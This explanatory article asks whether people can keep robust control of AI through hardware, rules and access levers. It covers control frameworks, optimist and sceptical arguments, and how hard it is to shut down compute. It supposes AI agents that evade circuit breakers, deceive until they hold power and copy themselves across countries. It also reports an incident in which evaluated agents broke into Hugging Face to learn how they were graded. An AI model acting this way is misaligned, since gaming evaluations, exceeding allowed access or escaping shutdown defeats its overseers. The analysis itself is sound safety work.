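# Can humans keep robust control over an AI's environment, rules and levers?

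## What does it mean to control an AI's environment, rules and levers?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide what AI systems do, and to stop them when they do something else. There are two broad ways to get it. The first is alignment, which means training a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The second is to control everything around the system, meaning the buildings and chips it runs on, the rules its operators have to obey, and the networks and accounts through which it acts. A common claim is that the second way will keep people in charge of an AI however capable it becomes, because people own its machines, write its operators' rules and run its networks.

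The premise is true at present. The step to the conclusion is harder to justify, because it depends on what "in charge" means and on whether the levers people hold would work as expected when used. A *lever* is anything a person or institution can use to limit or stop an AI system. Some levers are rules. Others are *physical resources*, meaning the chips, data centres, electricity and maintenance work that a system needs to run. The rest are *channels*, the routes by which a system affects the world, such as a network connection, an account, a password or other credential, a machine, or a person who acts on the system's output.

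### From a request to an action

An AI model today is a file of numbers called *weights*. *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Producing the file through training is very expensive, but anyone with a copy and enough chips can then run it. A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, can keep the file on machines it controls and sell access. It can also publish the file, but then it can no longer switch the model off. The result is an *open-weight model*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download.

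Large models run in data centres, which are warehouses of specialised chips with a heavy electricity supply, cooling and fast network links. A model by itself only turns an input into an output, typically text into text. An *agent* combines a model with software that turns some of that text into actions, carried out over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or an account.

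Codex, a programming agent from OpenAI, is a useful example because an engineer at the company has published an account of how it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version that runs on a programmer's own computer. Suppose the programmer asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. Codex assembles a longer text, called the prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of which files and networks the agent can access and when it must ask permission, the folder it is working in, and the programmer's request. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs and returns text. Sometimes that text is a final answer. More often, in a task like this, it is a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README file. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it on the programmer's machine,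 adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

Every kind of lever has a place in this loop. Some rules enter as text in the prompt, where system messages outrank those from the developer of the application, which outrank the user's. Other rules are outside the prompt, in terms of service, company policy and law. A rule in a prompt works only as far as the model follows it, so Codex also has a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the machine that limits what a command can touch. But the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, and any tool the user plugs in from another server has to enforce its own limits.

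Most of the physical resources are on OpenAI's side, not on the programmer's laptop. If OpenAI's servers go down, the loop stops at its next call to the model, although a command already running on the laptop continues. Users can also change the setting that determines where Codex sends its prompts. They can choose any server that offers the same interface, so a different model on different chips can take over the loop.

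The channels are more or less the items in the tool list: the command line, the folders Codex may write to, and a web search, which has external access switched off in Bolin's sample. The programmer who reads the answer and acts on it is also a channel.

Nobody holds all of these levers.

| Holder | Levers | What they leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the top-ranking instructions, user accounts | Copies of the weights that others hold |
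| Cloud provider | The servers, where the developer rents them | Servers the developer owns or rents elsewhere |
| Chip maker | New chips, spare parts, software updates | Chips already in place |
| Grid operator | Electricity to a site | Sites with their own generators |
| Network operator | Links between sites and to the wider internet | Work that goes on inside one site |
| Customer | Its own machines, folder permissions, passwords, approvals | The same model in other customers' hands |
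| State | Laws, licences, court orders, in the end force | Machines and companies beyond its borders |

The state comes closest to controlling all of an AI's environment, rules and levers, since it can give orders to the other parties that control parts of them, but it acts through those parties and largely at their speed.

### Four grades of control

Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers, and the finance director has a stop button. She has at least *nominal control*, meaning the right, or the apparent means, to stop or redirect the system. If the button only closes the screen where she watches the payments, she has only nominal control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such controls "pseudo-options", and a malfunctioning stop button is one of their examples.

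*Effective control* is being able in practice to stop or redirect a system in time, with consequences the holder will accept. The director can lack it even when the button works. If nobody in the company remembers how to pay four thousand suppliers by hand, the director will never press it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes organisations in this position, which still have legal authority and physical access but no workable alternative to the system they could switch off.

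Once both faults are repaired, the director can halt the agent within a minute, and her staff can manage for a week without it. On Friday she halts it because she suspects that one supplier is a fraud. But the agent has already scheduled the supplier's payment with the bank, and the bank pays on Monday. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the general distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. *Decisive control* is effective control that settles the outcome when the system's behaviour conflicts with what the human wants. The director would have had it if she could also have frozen the account.

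With that power too, she wins the Friday dispute, but she might lose the next one. The fraud may come to light at three in the morning. The head of purchasing, whose bonus depends on deliveries, may overrule her. An agent that works against her may split the payment among suppliers she has no reason to suspect. *Robust control* is decisive control that survives errors, surprises, an AI that works against it, and rivalry between people.

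The claim that people will stay in charge whatever an AI can do requires this last grade of control, at least for the conflicts that matter most. The fact that computers have plugs, the everyday observation behind the claim, establishes much less. So does having a *kill switch*, a prepared technical, contractual or legal means of halting a system quickly. A kill switch gives its owner nominal control as soon as it is installed, but whether it gives more has to be investigated.

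### Control as setting and reaching goals

All four grades describe influence over a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people want that influence for. A farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest, the paper notes, so influence over things is at best part of control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone desires.

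Each qualification excludes some cases from counting as control. Nobody controls a journey faster than light, because the goal is unattainable. Winning the lottery without cheating is attainable, but not reliably. The sun rises reliably, but humanity doesn't control the sunrise because it happens without our help. Chin and colleagues also separate the *entity* that sets a goal (a person, a company, a state, even a field of research) from the *system* it uses to reach the goal. The two can overlap, as when a teacher sets the aims of a lesson and is also much of the means of achieving them.

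On this account, an entity needs four things to be in control, including the ability to set goals and to reset them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who is on the way to the airport when she hears that the road ahead is jammed. She can change her route, her flight or her day of travel, each time changing a lower goal to save a higher one. If she cannot let go of the original route, she loses the holiday. The equivalent for AI would be a ministry that has spent so much on automating a benefits system that it cannot bring itself to change the system's purpose.

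Second, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Thermostats and governments both have one. Any part can fail on its own: the sensor may report late, the decision may rest on a faulty picture of the situation, or the intervention may not take effect. Chin and colleagues borrow a result from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that a good regulator needs a good model of whatever it regulates. A supervisor who reads a sample of the logs the next morning has a loop, but a slow one for overseeing an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

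The third requirement, *requisite variety*, comes from Ashby. A controller needs enough different responses to meet the disturbances from its surroundings. Suppose twelve different disturbances can strike a system, and any single response leads to a different result for each. A controller with one response faces twelve possible results. With three responses it can reduce the number to four at best, because at least one response has to serve four or more disturbances. It needs twelve responses to have any chance of holding the system to the single result it wants. A powerful response doesn't make up for a lack of variety. A cloud provider that can only cut off a customer has a very powerful lever but a variety of one, and that lever is little use against an agent that does its job well except for one bad habit.

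Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's *intrinsic variety*, which is what it can do, from its *effective variety*, which is what it will do. Effective variety has to match the disturbances. A boiler strong enough for a blizzard does not heat the house if someone has capped it to save fuel, and a thermostat fails in any weather if it takes the temperature only once a year. Likewise, the finance director's power to stop the payments is not an effective lever, because the director would never use it.

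The last requirement is that the goals of subsystems agree well enough with the goals of the whole where they meet. A delivery company needs its drivers to intend to deliver the parcels, but it doesn't matter whether they play the guitar in the evening. This requirement is in tension with the third, because rules that keep a driver in line also limit what the driver can do when the road floods. Similarly, letting an AI agent run commands without asking makes it more useful but harder to supervise, while an agent that must ask before every command is close to useless. People who deploy agents make this trade-off every time they choose an approval setting.

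In this framework, an entity is in control of a plausible goal if it has a system available that can reliably bring that goal about. An entity can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. So the question "are humans in control?" can't be answered without specifying which humans and what level of goal.

People can lose control at one level and keep it at another. In Chin and colleagues' account of the *Titanic*, the captain lost control of the ship and of his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and their date of arrival but still achieved the goals that mattered more to them, staying alive and reaching America. Similarly, the user of an agent may have no idea which command it will run next and still decide which projects it works on. It is just as important to ask which people have control. A driver who steals a delivery company's truck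 takes control of it from the company. When a developer withdraws a model on which a customer has built its business, people have controlled an AI, but the customer had no say in the decision.

### Definitions that look only at the AI

Much of the literature defines control by describing its loss, which it attributes to the AI. Chin and colleagues quote one definition in which control fails when human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording to limit emergency planning to catastrophic cases and to distinguish those from which people can recover ("extremely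 costly") from those from which they can't ("impossible"). Such definitions typically describe a *rogue AI*, a system acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it.

In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a policy practitioner calls loss of control "poorly defined to date" because it covers both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. One remedy is to grade cases, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does, by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. A case that is low on both scales is a deviation, one that is severe but easy to interrupt is bounded loss of control, and one that is high on both is strict loss of control.

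Grading does not help with what the same paper calls passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do so or because they trust the results. No system breaks a constraint, so under a definition based only on constraints it is hard to say what anyone has lost. Under Chin and colleagues' account, people have lost control of their goals if they no longer set them, or can no longer reach them without help they cannot refuse. This can happen without the AI gaining any control. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI is trying to run the courts. The account also implies that people might keep control of what they care about without commanding every system, much as a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without steering each sheep.

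Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control is broad enough to include both a broken thermostat and a civilisation that cannot turn off its machines. They accept this, and add that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a very long time. They also let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so the yes-or-no result of *f* depends on that person's judgement. The claim about staying in charge still depends on the narrower question of who prevails when an AI and its owners conflict, but the broader definition explains why prevailing might not be enough. A hospital could have a perfectly constrained AI agent that it can switch off at any moment, and still have a serious problem because it can no longer run its wards without the agent.

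### What has to be true when someone reaches for a lever

Sienicki and Sienicki consider the objection that humans will remain in control because they build the systems, supply the infrastructure and make the law. They grant that these are important means of control. Where safety depends on a human stepping in, they say, humans need enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or constrain the activity. Some safeguards, such as an automatic spending limit, work without a human stepping in.

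The three conditions in Sienicki and Sienicki describe a person who is free to act and wants to, but they leave out a good deal. Sterz and colleagues also require the person supervising a system to have *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Elsewhere in their paper, Sienicki and Sienicki discuss authority, and activity that continues after one component stops. The list of five below combines this material and appears in neither paper.

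1. *The lever works.* Pulling it really does stop or limit the system it acts on.
2. *Knowledge in time.* Someone who can have it pulled learns of the problem while pulling it still helps. This folds information and time into one condition, because knowledge that arrives late is worth no more than none.
3. *Authority.* That person may give the order and the people at the switch will carry it out, which is where a formal right to decide can part company with real authority.
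4. *Willingness.* The holder would rather pay the price of using the lever than live with the consequences of leaving it alone.
5. *No substitute route.* The system cannot carry on over other chips, another account or other people.

The finance director's button failed the first condition in one version of the story and the fourth in another. The payment that went through on Monday failed the fifth.

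All five have to hold at once, and people who find each of them likely tend to underrate how much that demands. Suppose each holds with a probability of 90%, and that they are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. The probability that all five hold is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59,

or about 59%. At 95% each the product is 77%, and at 99% it is 95%. To be 90% sure of the whole, one would need about 98% on every condition. The 90% is an illustration and nobody has measured it.

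It is also doubtful that the conditions are independent, and assuming they are could make the estimate too high or too low. With five conditions at 90% each, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the failures always occur together and 50% if no two ever coincide. There are reasons to expect some of both. A holder who knows little about a problem will also be reluctant to act on it, so those failures tend to occur together. But a lever with no way around it is usually drastic, such as cutting the power to a whole site, and people hesitate to use drastic levers, so improving the fifth condition makes the fourth less likely to hold.

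A spare lever helps only if it can still work when the first one fails. Two levers that each succeed 59% of the time, independently, give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective arrangements that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure, institutions or sources of information. If two levers share all of these, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 59%. The number of levers in human hands is therefore a poor guide to how safe anyone is, even though the table above lists seven holders, most of them with several levers.

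All of these figures also assume that the probabilities stay fixed while people decide what to do. That is reasonable for a flood or a software fault. But an AI working against its controllers would look for the weakest of the five and target it, so its owners could learn little from a success rate measured in drills without an opponent.

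## Why do some researchers expect humans to keep the upper hand?

In May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk on whether digital computers can think. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. He added that people might keep such machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who quotes the remark in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), says Turing did not put much faith in the idea. That is a fair reading, though Turing said very little about the idea. He introduced it with "even if we could" and said that people would feel humbled all the same.

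Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, another talk from 1951. He expected that once machines had begun to think, they would outstrip people before long and at some stage take control. In his sketch, a schoolmaster teaches the machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and a mechanic who suspects a fault can return the machine to an earlier state and have the lesson repeated. Rewards and resets are among the levers that optimists now count on, but Turing expected machines to take control despite them, and he did not explain why these levers would stop being enough.

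Russell writes that when people worry about very capable machines, perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off". The more careful optimists rely much less on this argument.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out the optimistic case at length. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

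Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power rather than intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another addition to human power. People would lose control of it only if growing capability brought AI systems more and more power, and that power led to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from becoming powerful. They say that people who worry about superintelligence tend to think this is hopeless, and so concentrate on making powerful systems benign.

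This is feasible as long as AI gains power only when people give it. A model may choose drugs better than any doctor in a hospital, but it can't prescribe them until the hospital connects it to the pharmacy. Organisations are slow to make such connections when mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as by estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because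 factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects of AI to arrive over decades, with plenty of room for people to shape them.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects to inferring from AI's gradual impacts that it is continuous with past technologies, and rejects the claim that controlling AI needs no breakthroughs. The objection has force, because slow adoption gives people time to build controls but doesn't show that the controls will hold once the hospital has made the connection. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claims to a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today, and about what comes after that they write "We do not know." Their essay doesn't offer an argument that people will stay in charge *whatever*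 an AI can do.

An AI system can also gain power without any institution deciding to grant it. A system that is good enough at breaking into computers can take access it was not given, and one that is good enough at persuasion can get someone with access to act on its behalf.

### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer about persuasion follows from their broader view that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They grant that chess is an exception, because speed decides the game and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they think few real tasks are like chess. Where people need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. In many other tasks, they argue, people already perform close to the best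 possible level.

These researchers base their view on two predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

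The forecasting prediction rests on what they call irreducible error, the part of any forecast's error that comes from chance. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 0.7, and her expected score (lower is better) is

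0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

A decent forecaster who says 0.8 expects 0.22. No machine can beat 0.21 on this question, so there is little left to win.

The weak point is calling the error "irreducible", because its size depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who follows the national press may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, while someone who has also read every local newspaper in the country may give 90%, and the best expected score then falls from 0.21 to 0.09. Whether AI can forecast better than a good team therefore depends on how much useful information the team leaves unread.

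Many apparent tests would not settle the prediction as worded. It concerns trained teams with tools, so a model that beats the general public or a lone expert would not disprove it. Neither would a model whose lead comes from questions about share prices. The prediction also covers only the quality of answers. If a model merely equals a good team but can answer ten thousand questions overnight, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but whoever runs the model still has a considerable advantage in planning.

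The claim about persuasion depends mainly on the phrase about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation in which subjects either lost nothing by being persuaded or gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They point out that people often donate voluntarily, so such a test shows little about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

If an AI won over more people than champion debaters could, or raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, that would count against the idea that skilled people are already near the limit of what persuasion can do. Debaters and canvassers are trained humans on any reasonable reading. But the result would not refute the prediction as worded, because although a donation costs the donor money, Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside such acts as too ordinary.

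They also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations, such as limited patience in persuasion. If an AI won because it never tired of a conversation, they could dispute whether the win counted. But it makes no difference to someone trying to keep control of an AI whether it won through brilliance or stamina.

Another problem would remain even if the prediction came true. Much of what could weaken human control does not go against the interest of the person who does it. An engineer serves her own interest when she gives an agent wider permissions to finish a job by Friday, as does a manager who leaves a profitable system running for another week while someone looks into an odd log entry. An AI could get either result with ordinary persuasion, which the prediction does not rule out.

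### Borrowed tools

If people using AI can roughly match AI acting alone, keeping control becomes an engineering problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many methods for it, most of them from older fields such as system safety and cybersecurity. They reject requiring a person to approve every action. In most settings, they say, the person ends up approving everything without real review, or the business goes to a competitor that skips the approval step.

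The finance director whose AI agent pays suppliers could use nearly all of these safeguards. She could begin with *auditing*, by running the agent on last year's invoices before it handles any money. *Monitoring* would alert her staff when payments depart from the usual pattern. A *fail-safe* would stop the agent from paying anyone if it lost its connection to the accounts. A *circuit breaker* would halt all payments when the hourly total passed a set limit. Stock markets adopted curbs of this kind after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent could schedule payments but could not add a supplier or change a bank account number. If she had made the agent's actions *reversible*, by holding each payment for a few days before the bank released it, she could still have cancelled the suspect payment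 on the Monday after she tried to stop it.

Some of these tools, such as the fail-safe and the circuit breaker, work automatically. Levers normally depend on someone noticing a problem in time and being willing to act, but these tools don't. No single tool has to be perfect, because the agent would have to get past several of them to do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also include newer ideas from AI safety research, such as having a simpler and more reliable AI oversee a more capable one.

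The tools have drawbacks. An agent that cannot add a supplier leaves that work to a person, and a company that holds every payment for three days will annoy the people it pays. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to remove such bottlenecks an "ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting risks to act as a natural check. That check is weaker when one person benefits from the saving and another bears the risk. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be reversed. And a circuit breaker designed for malfunctions gives less protection against an agent that can use information about the limit to stay just below it.

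### Will companies use them?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of the pressure to keep AI under control, with regulation filling the gaps, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations trust a system with major jobs only after it has done minor ones well, so one that takes orders too literally would fail long before anyone gave it a major job. A system might also behave well only until it has power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

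Their main case study is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they credit with a strong safety culture, came to lead the field in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote. They believe safety helped cause success, and the histories of Cruise and Uber support this. But four companies are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind after a regulator acted against it, so the case is evidence about markets where the state enforces safety.

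They also offer social media as a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators corrected them in good time. After a car crash it is fairly clear whose product failed, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds have done. By this reasoning, market pressure will push AI developers to fix failures that are visible and traceable, but will do much less about diffuse ones.

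Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a separate analysis. The exclusion is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out the deployments with the weakest market discipline. An army has no customers to lose, and a rival's progress gives it a constant reason to accept risks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another gap, which is that a very large company's failure could do immense damage before market discipline took effect. Their answer is policies to decentralise AI.

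In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which the company was evaluating, got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also concede that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

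They still hold that known methods of control work, and argue that these methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident but OpenAI did not use them. They do not claim that the methods will be enough for future agents. They call for more research on control, usable products based on it, and changes inside companies so that people adopt them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

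This defence supports the claim that controls exist but weakens the claim that companies can be relied on to use them. It also leaves a gap in the market argument, because no customer could have rejected the agents that attacked Hugging Face when OpenAI was not yet selling their work. The argument about the paperclip robot has the same problem. It assumes that a system shows its faults in a harmless trial and that the trial protects everyone else, but in this case the harm occurred during the trial.

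Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents also support part of their original view, which they call the continuity hypothesis. People discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence against the idea that the first failure will be one humans can't recover from. But it is reassuring only while agents remain clumsy and the public remains attentive, and either may change. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change their behaviour, and treat that as a test of the framework.

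### Access to the model itself

Narayanan and Kapoor trust mainly in what surrounds a model. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that the model itself is unusually easy to govern, and put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. Parents and teachers can shape a child only through examples, rewards and punishments, without seeing what is going on in the child's brain, yet most people turn out reasonably well. An AI's developer has far better means. It can read and change every number in the model, decide what the model sees, and run the same experiment thousands of times, wiping the model's memory after each run so that it never adapts to the testing.

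Belrose and Pope apply this to the fear that a model might secretly plot against its makers. Developers train models by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges every weight in whatever direction improves the model's performance. Belrose and Pope argue that plotting would take up circuitry that could be improving performance instead, so training will tend to remove the plotting and reuse the circuitry.

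In his reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that developers can inspect and alter every weight, but denies that this means they understand the model. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, he says, he might need decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas aircraft designers can usually explain an odd tilt fairly soon.

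Byrnes's main objection is that the argument assumes future AI will resemble the language models of 2023. A person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed, with no new input. If an AI can do that, whoever controls its inputs controls much less of what it will conclude. Byrnes also expects future systems to keep learning as they work, as brains do. A test result then goes out of date as soon as the system learns something new, because it is no longer the system the developer tested. On secret plots, he points out that people can harbour a desire for years without acting on it, and their brains do not overwrite it. He takes this to show that the argument from gradient descent doesn't cover every kind of learning. He grants that if powerful AI is trained much like the models of 2023, many of the optimists' claims are plausible, though he finds some of the pessimists'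 claims plausible too.

Agents have already weakened Belrose and Pope's point about controlling what a model reads, without any change in how models learn. In a laboratory test, the developer can write every word the model reads, but an agent such as Codex also reads command output and sometimes web pages, which no developer has read in advance. Their point about resets holds up better. A developer can still restore the original weights and delete any notes an agent has kept, but only for the copies it holds. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it for purposes its developer would never have allowed.

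In his other reply, Byrnes grants Belrose and Pope's technical claims for the sake of argument and supposes that there is an easy way to keep an AI under control. People would still have to use it, and he expects that some won't. Someone who badly wants to win a war or get rich may decide that the best tool is an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others will come to think it wrong to build minds that only serve, will trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or will be curious to see what happens. The world would then contain well-supervised AI systems alongside others that nobody controls, and the outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Byrnes leans towards pessimism but says that reasonable people can disagree.

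On reckless competitors, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation has ended such races before, in industries such as meatpacking and aviation, by making companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. To guard against a system that nobody controls, they propose strengthening what it might attack, since the defences that stop human criminals also work against a rogue AI. Their optimism therefore depends on defenders keeping pace with attackers, which they no longer take for granted in cybersecurity. In the September essay, they call it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance between the two, and they want urgent action without waiting for certainty.

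## Can the chips and the electricity be cut off?

When Turing talked about turning off the power, a computer filled a room and its operators could walk to the switch. A frontier model runs on thousands of chips, often in several buildings, and other copies may exist elsewhere. How hard the model is to cut off depends mainly on where the copies are and who owns the chips they run on.

A few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure is approximate, because Epoch's data miss some owners and compare different chips by their top speed at one kind of calculation. All five companies are American, so the US government could reach most of the world's AI hardware through them, if it had the legal power.

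The remaining 29% is still a lot of hardware. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's research, training and customer service together used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The chips outside the five companies therefore had two to three times the computing power OpenAI was using, and a rogue AI could keep running on a small fraction of them.

### One company's servers

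A model is easiest to cut off when it runs only on servers its developer controls. The developer can stop a single agent, withdraw the model from all its customers, or shut down the servers. Carrying out the command should take seconds or minutes, so most of the delay comes from deciding to give it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. When an AI monitor flags an agent's activity as apparently dangerous, staff must now pause that activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

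This rule makes stopping the default, so nobody has to persuade others to pause. But an agent can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI says it is working towards shutdowns that need no human decision in severe cases.

The developer will naturally prefer stopping one agent, which interrupts one job, to withdrawing the model, which interrupts every customer who uses it. That is sensible if the fault is in the agent's instructions, but if it is in the weights, every other copy has the same fault and is still running.

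Cutting off the electricity is much less selective, because it eventually stops everything in the building. Large data centres usually have batteries and generators, so a site that loses its grid supply can keep running until its fuel is gone. Governments can also restrict the supply in advance, as Texas did in August 2026 when it paused grid approvals for data centres. That pause applied only to new connections, so it could slow the industry's growth but not switch off anything already running.

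### Several data centres and several clouds

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five big companies for computing power. Their models therefore run at many sites they don't own, and Axios concludes that there is "no single plug to pull". This hardly matters if the developer is willing to shut the models down and still controls its own accounts, because it can send the same stop command to every site within minutes.

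Shutting the model down becomes difficult if the developer refuses or has lost control of those accounts. Every cloud provider then has to act, and the model keeps running if one delays. A provider can close the developer's account fairly quickly, but if copies are running under other customers' names, it has to find them or shut down a whole site or region.

A shutdown on that scale would affect people who have never used the model. When a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot around the world in November 2026, traders had to do business by phone and fax, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Microsoft said a cyberattack was not the cause. That outage was an accident involving email and office software. A deliberate shutdown of a large cloud region could also take down shops, hospitals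 and government offices that rent servers there, so the region's owner would want to be very sure before ordering one.

### Hardware the developer doesn't know about

If someone has stolen a model's weights, or a stranger is running a retrained copy of weights the developer published, the developer can no longer control that copy. The owner of the hardware can still switch the machines off, as can a cloud company that rents them out or police with a warrant. Once they have found the machines, this may take only minutes and disrupt little else. But finding them could take weeks or fail altogether, and everyone else who has the weights can keep running the model.

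Governments struggle to track chips even when they try hard. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have since reached China through grey markets, all of them versions Nvidia had deliberately made less powerful. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million further chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. These are estimates and allegations about secret trade, so the true numbers could be quite different, but they make it doubtful that any authority could list every cluster able to run a large model.

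While open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the most capable systems remain on hardware whose owners are known. This lag only delays the problem, and it has lately been a matter of months. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models are nine months behind, anyone can download a model with that ability in October. It will be no less dangerous then, even though the closed models will have moved further ahead.

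Control of the best hardware also loses value as models need fewer chips to run. Suppose that running a model with some dangerous ability takes 1,000 top chips today, and that the number halves every year as engineers find more efficient methods. The model would need about 31 chips after five years and one after ten. The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady decline has the same result. A government that watches every site with at least 1,000 chips would catch a site running the model today, but under the same rule it would miss one running it on 500 chips next year.

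Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, similarly concludes that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when policy stays the same. Export controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it, for instance by running the stronger closed models on their own software to find and repair weaknesses before open-weight models can exploit them. In the long run, Sytsma argues, control depends less on the models than on whatever turns them into harm.

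### Copies across the world

The hardest case is a rogue AI with copies running in many countries. A large model needs powerful chips to run, so the copies can't all run on home computers, but the model file fits on ordinary disks. Cutting the power stops a running copy but doesn't delete the file, so someone could start it again. Getting rid of the AI for good would mean finding the stored copies as well as the running ones.

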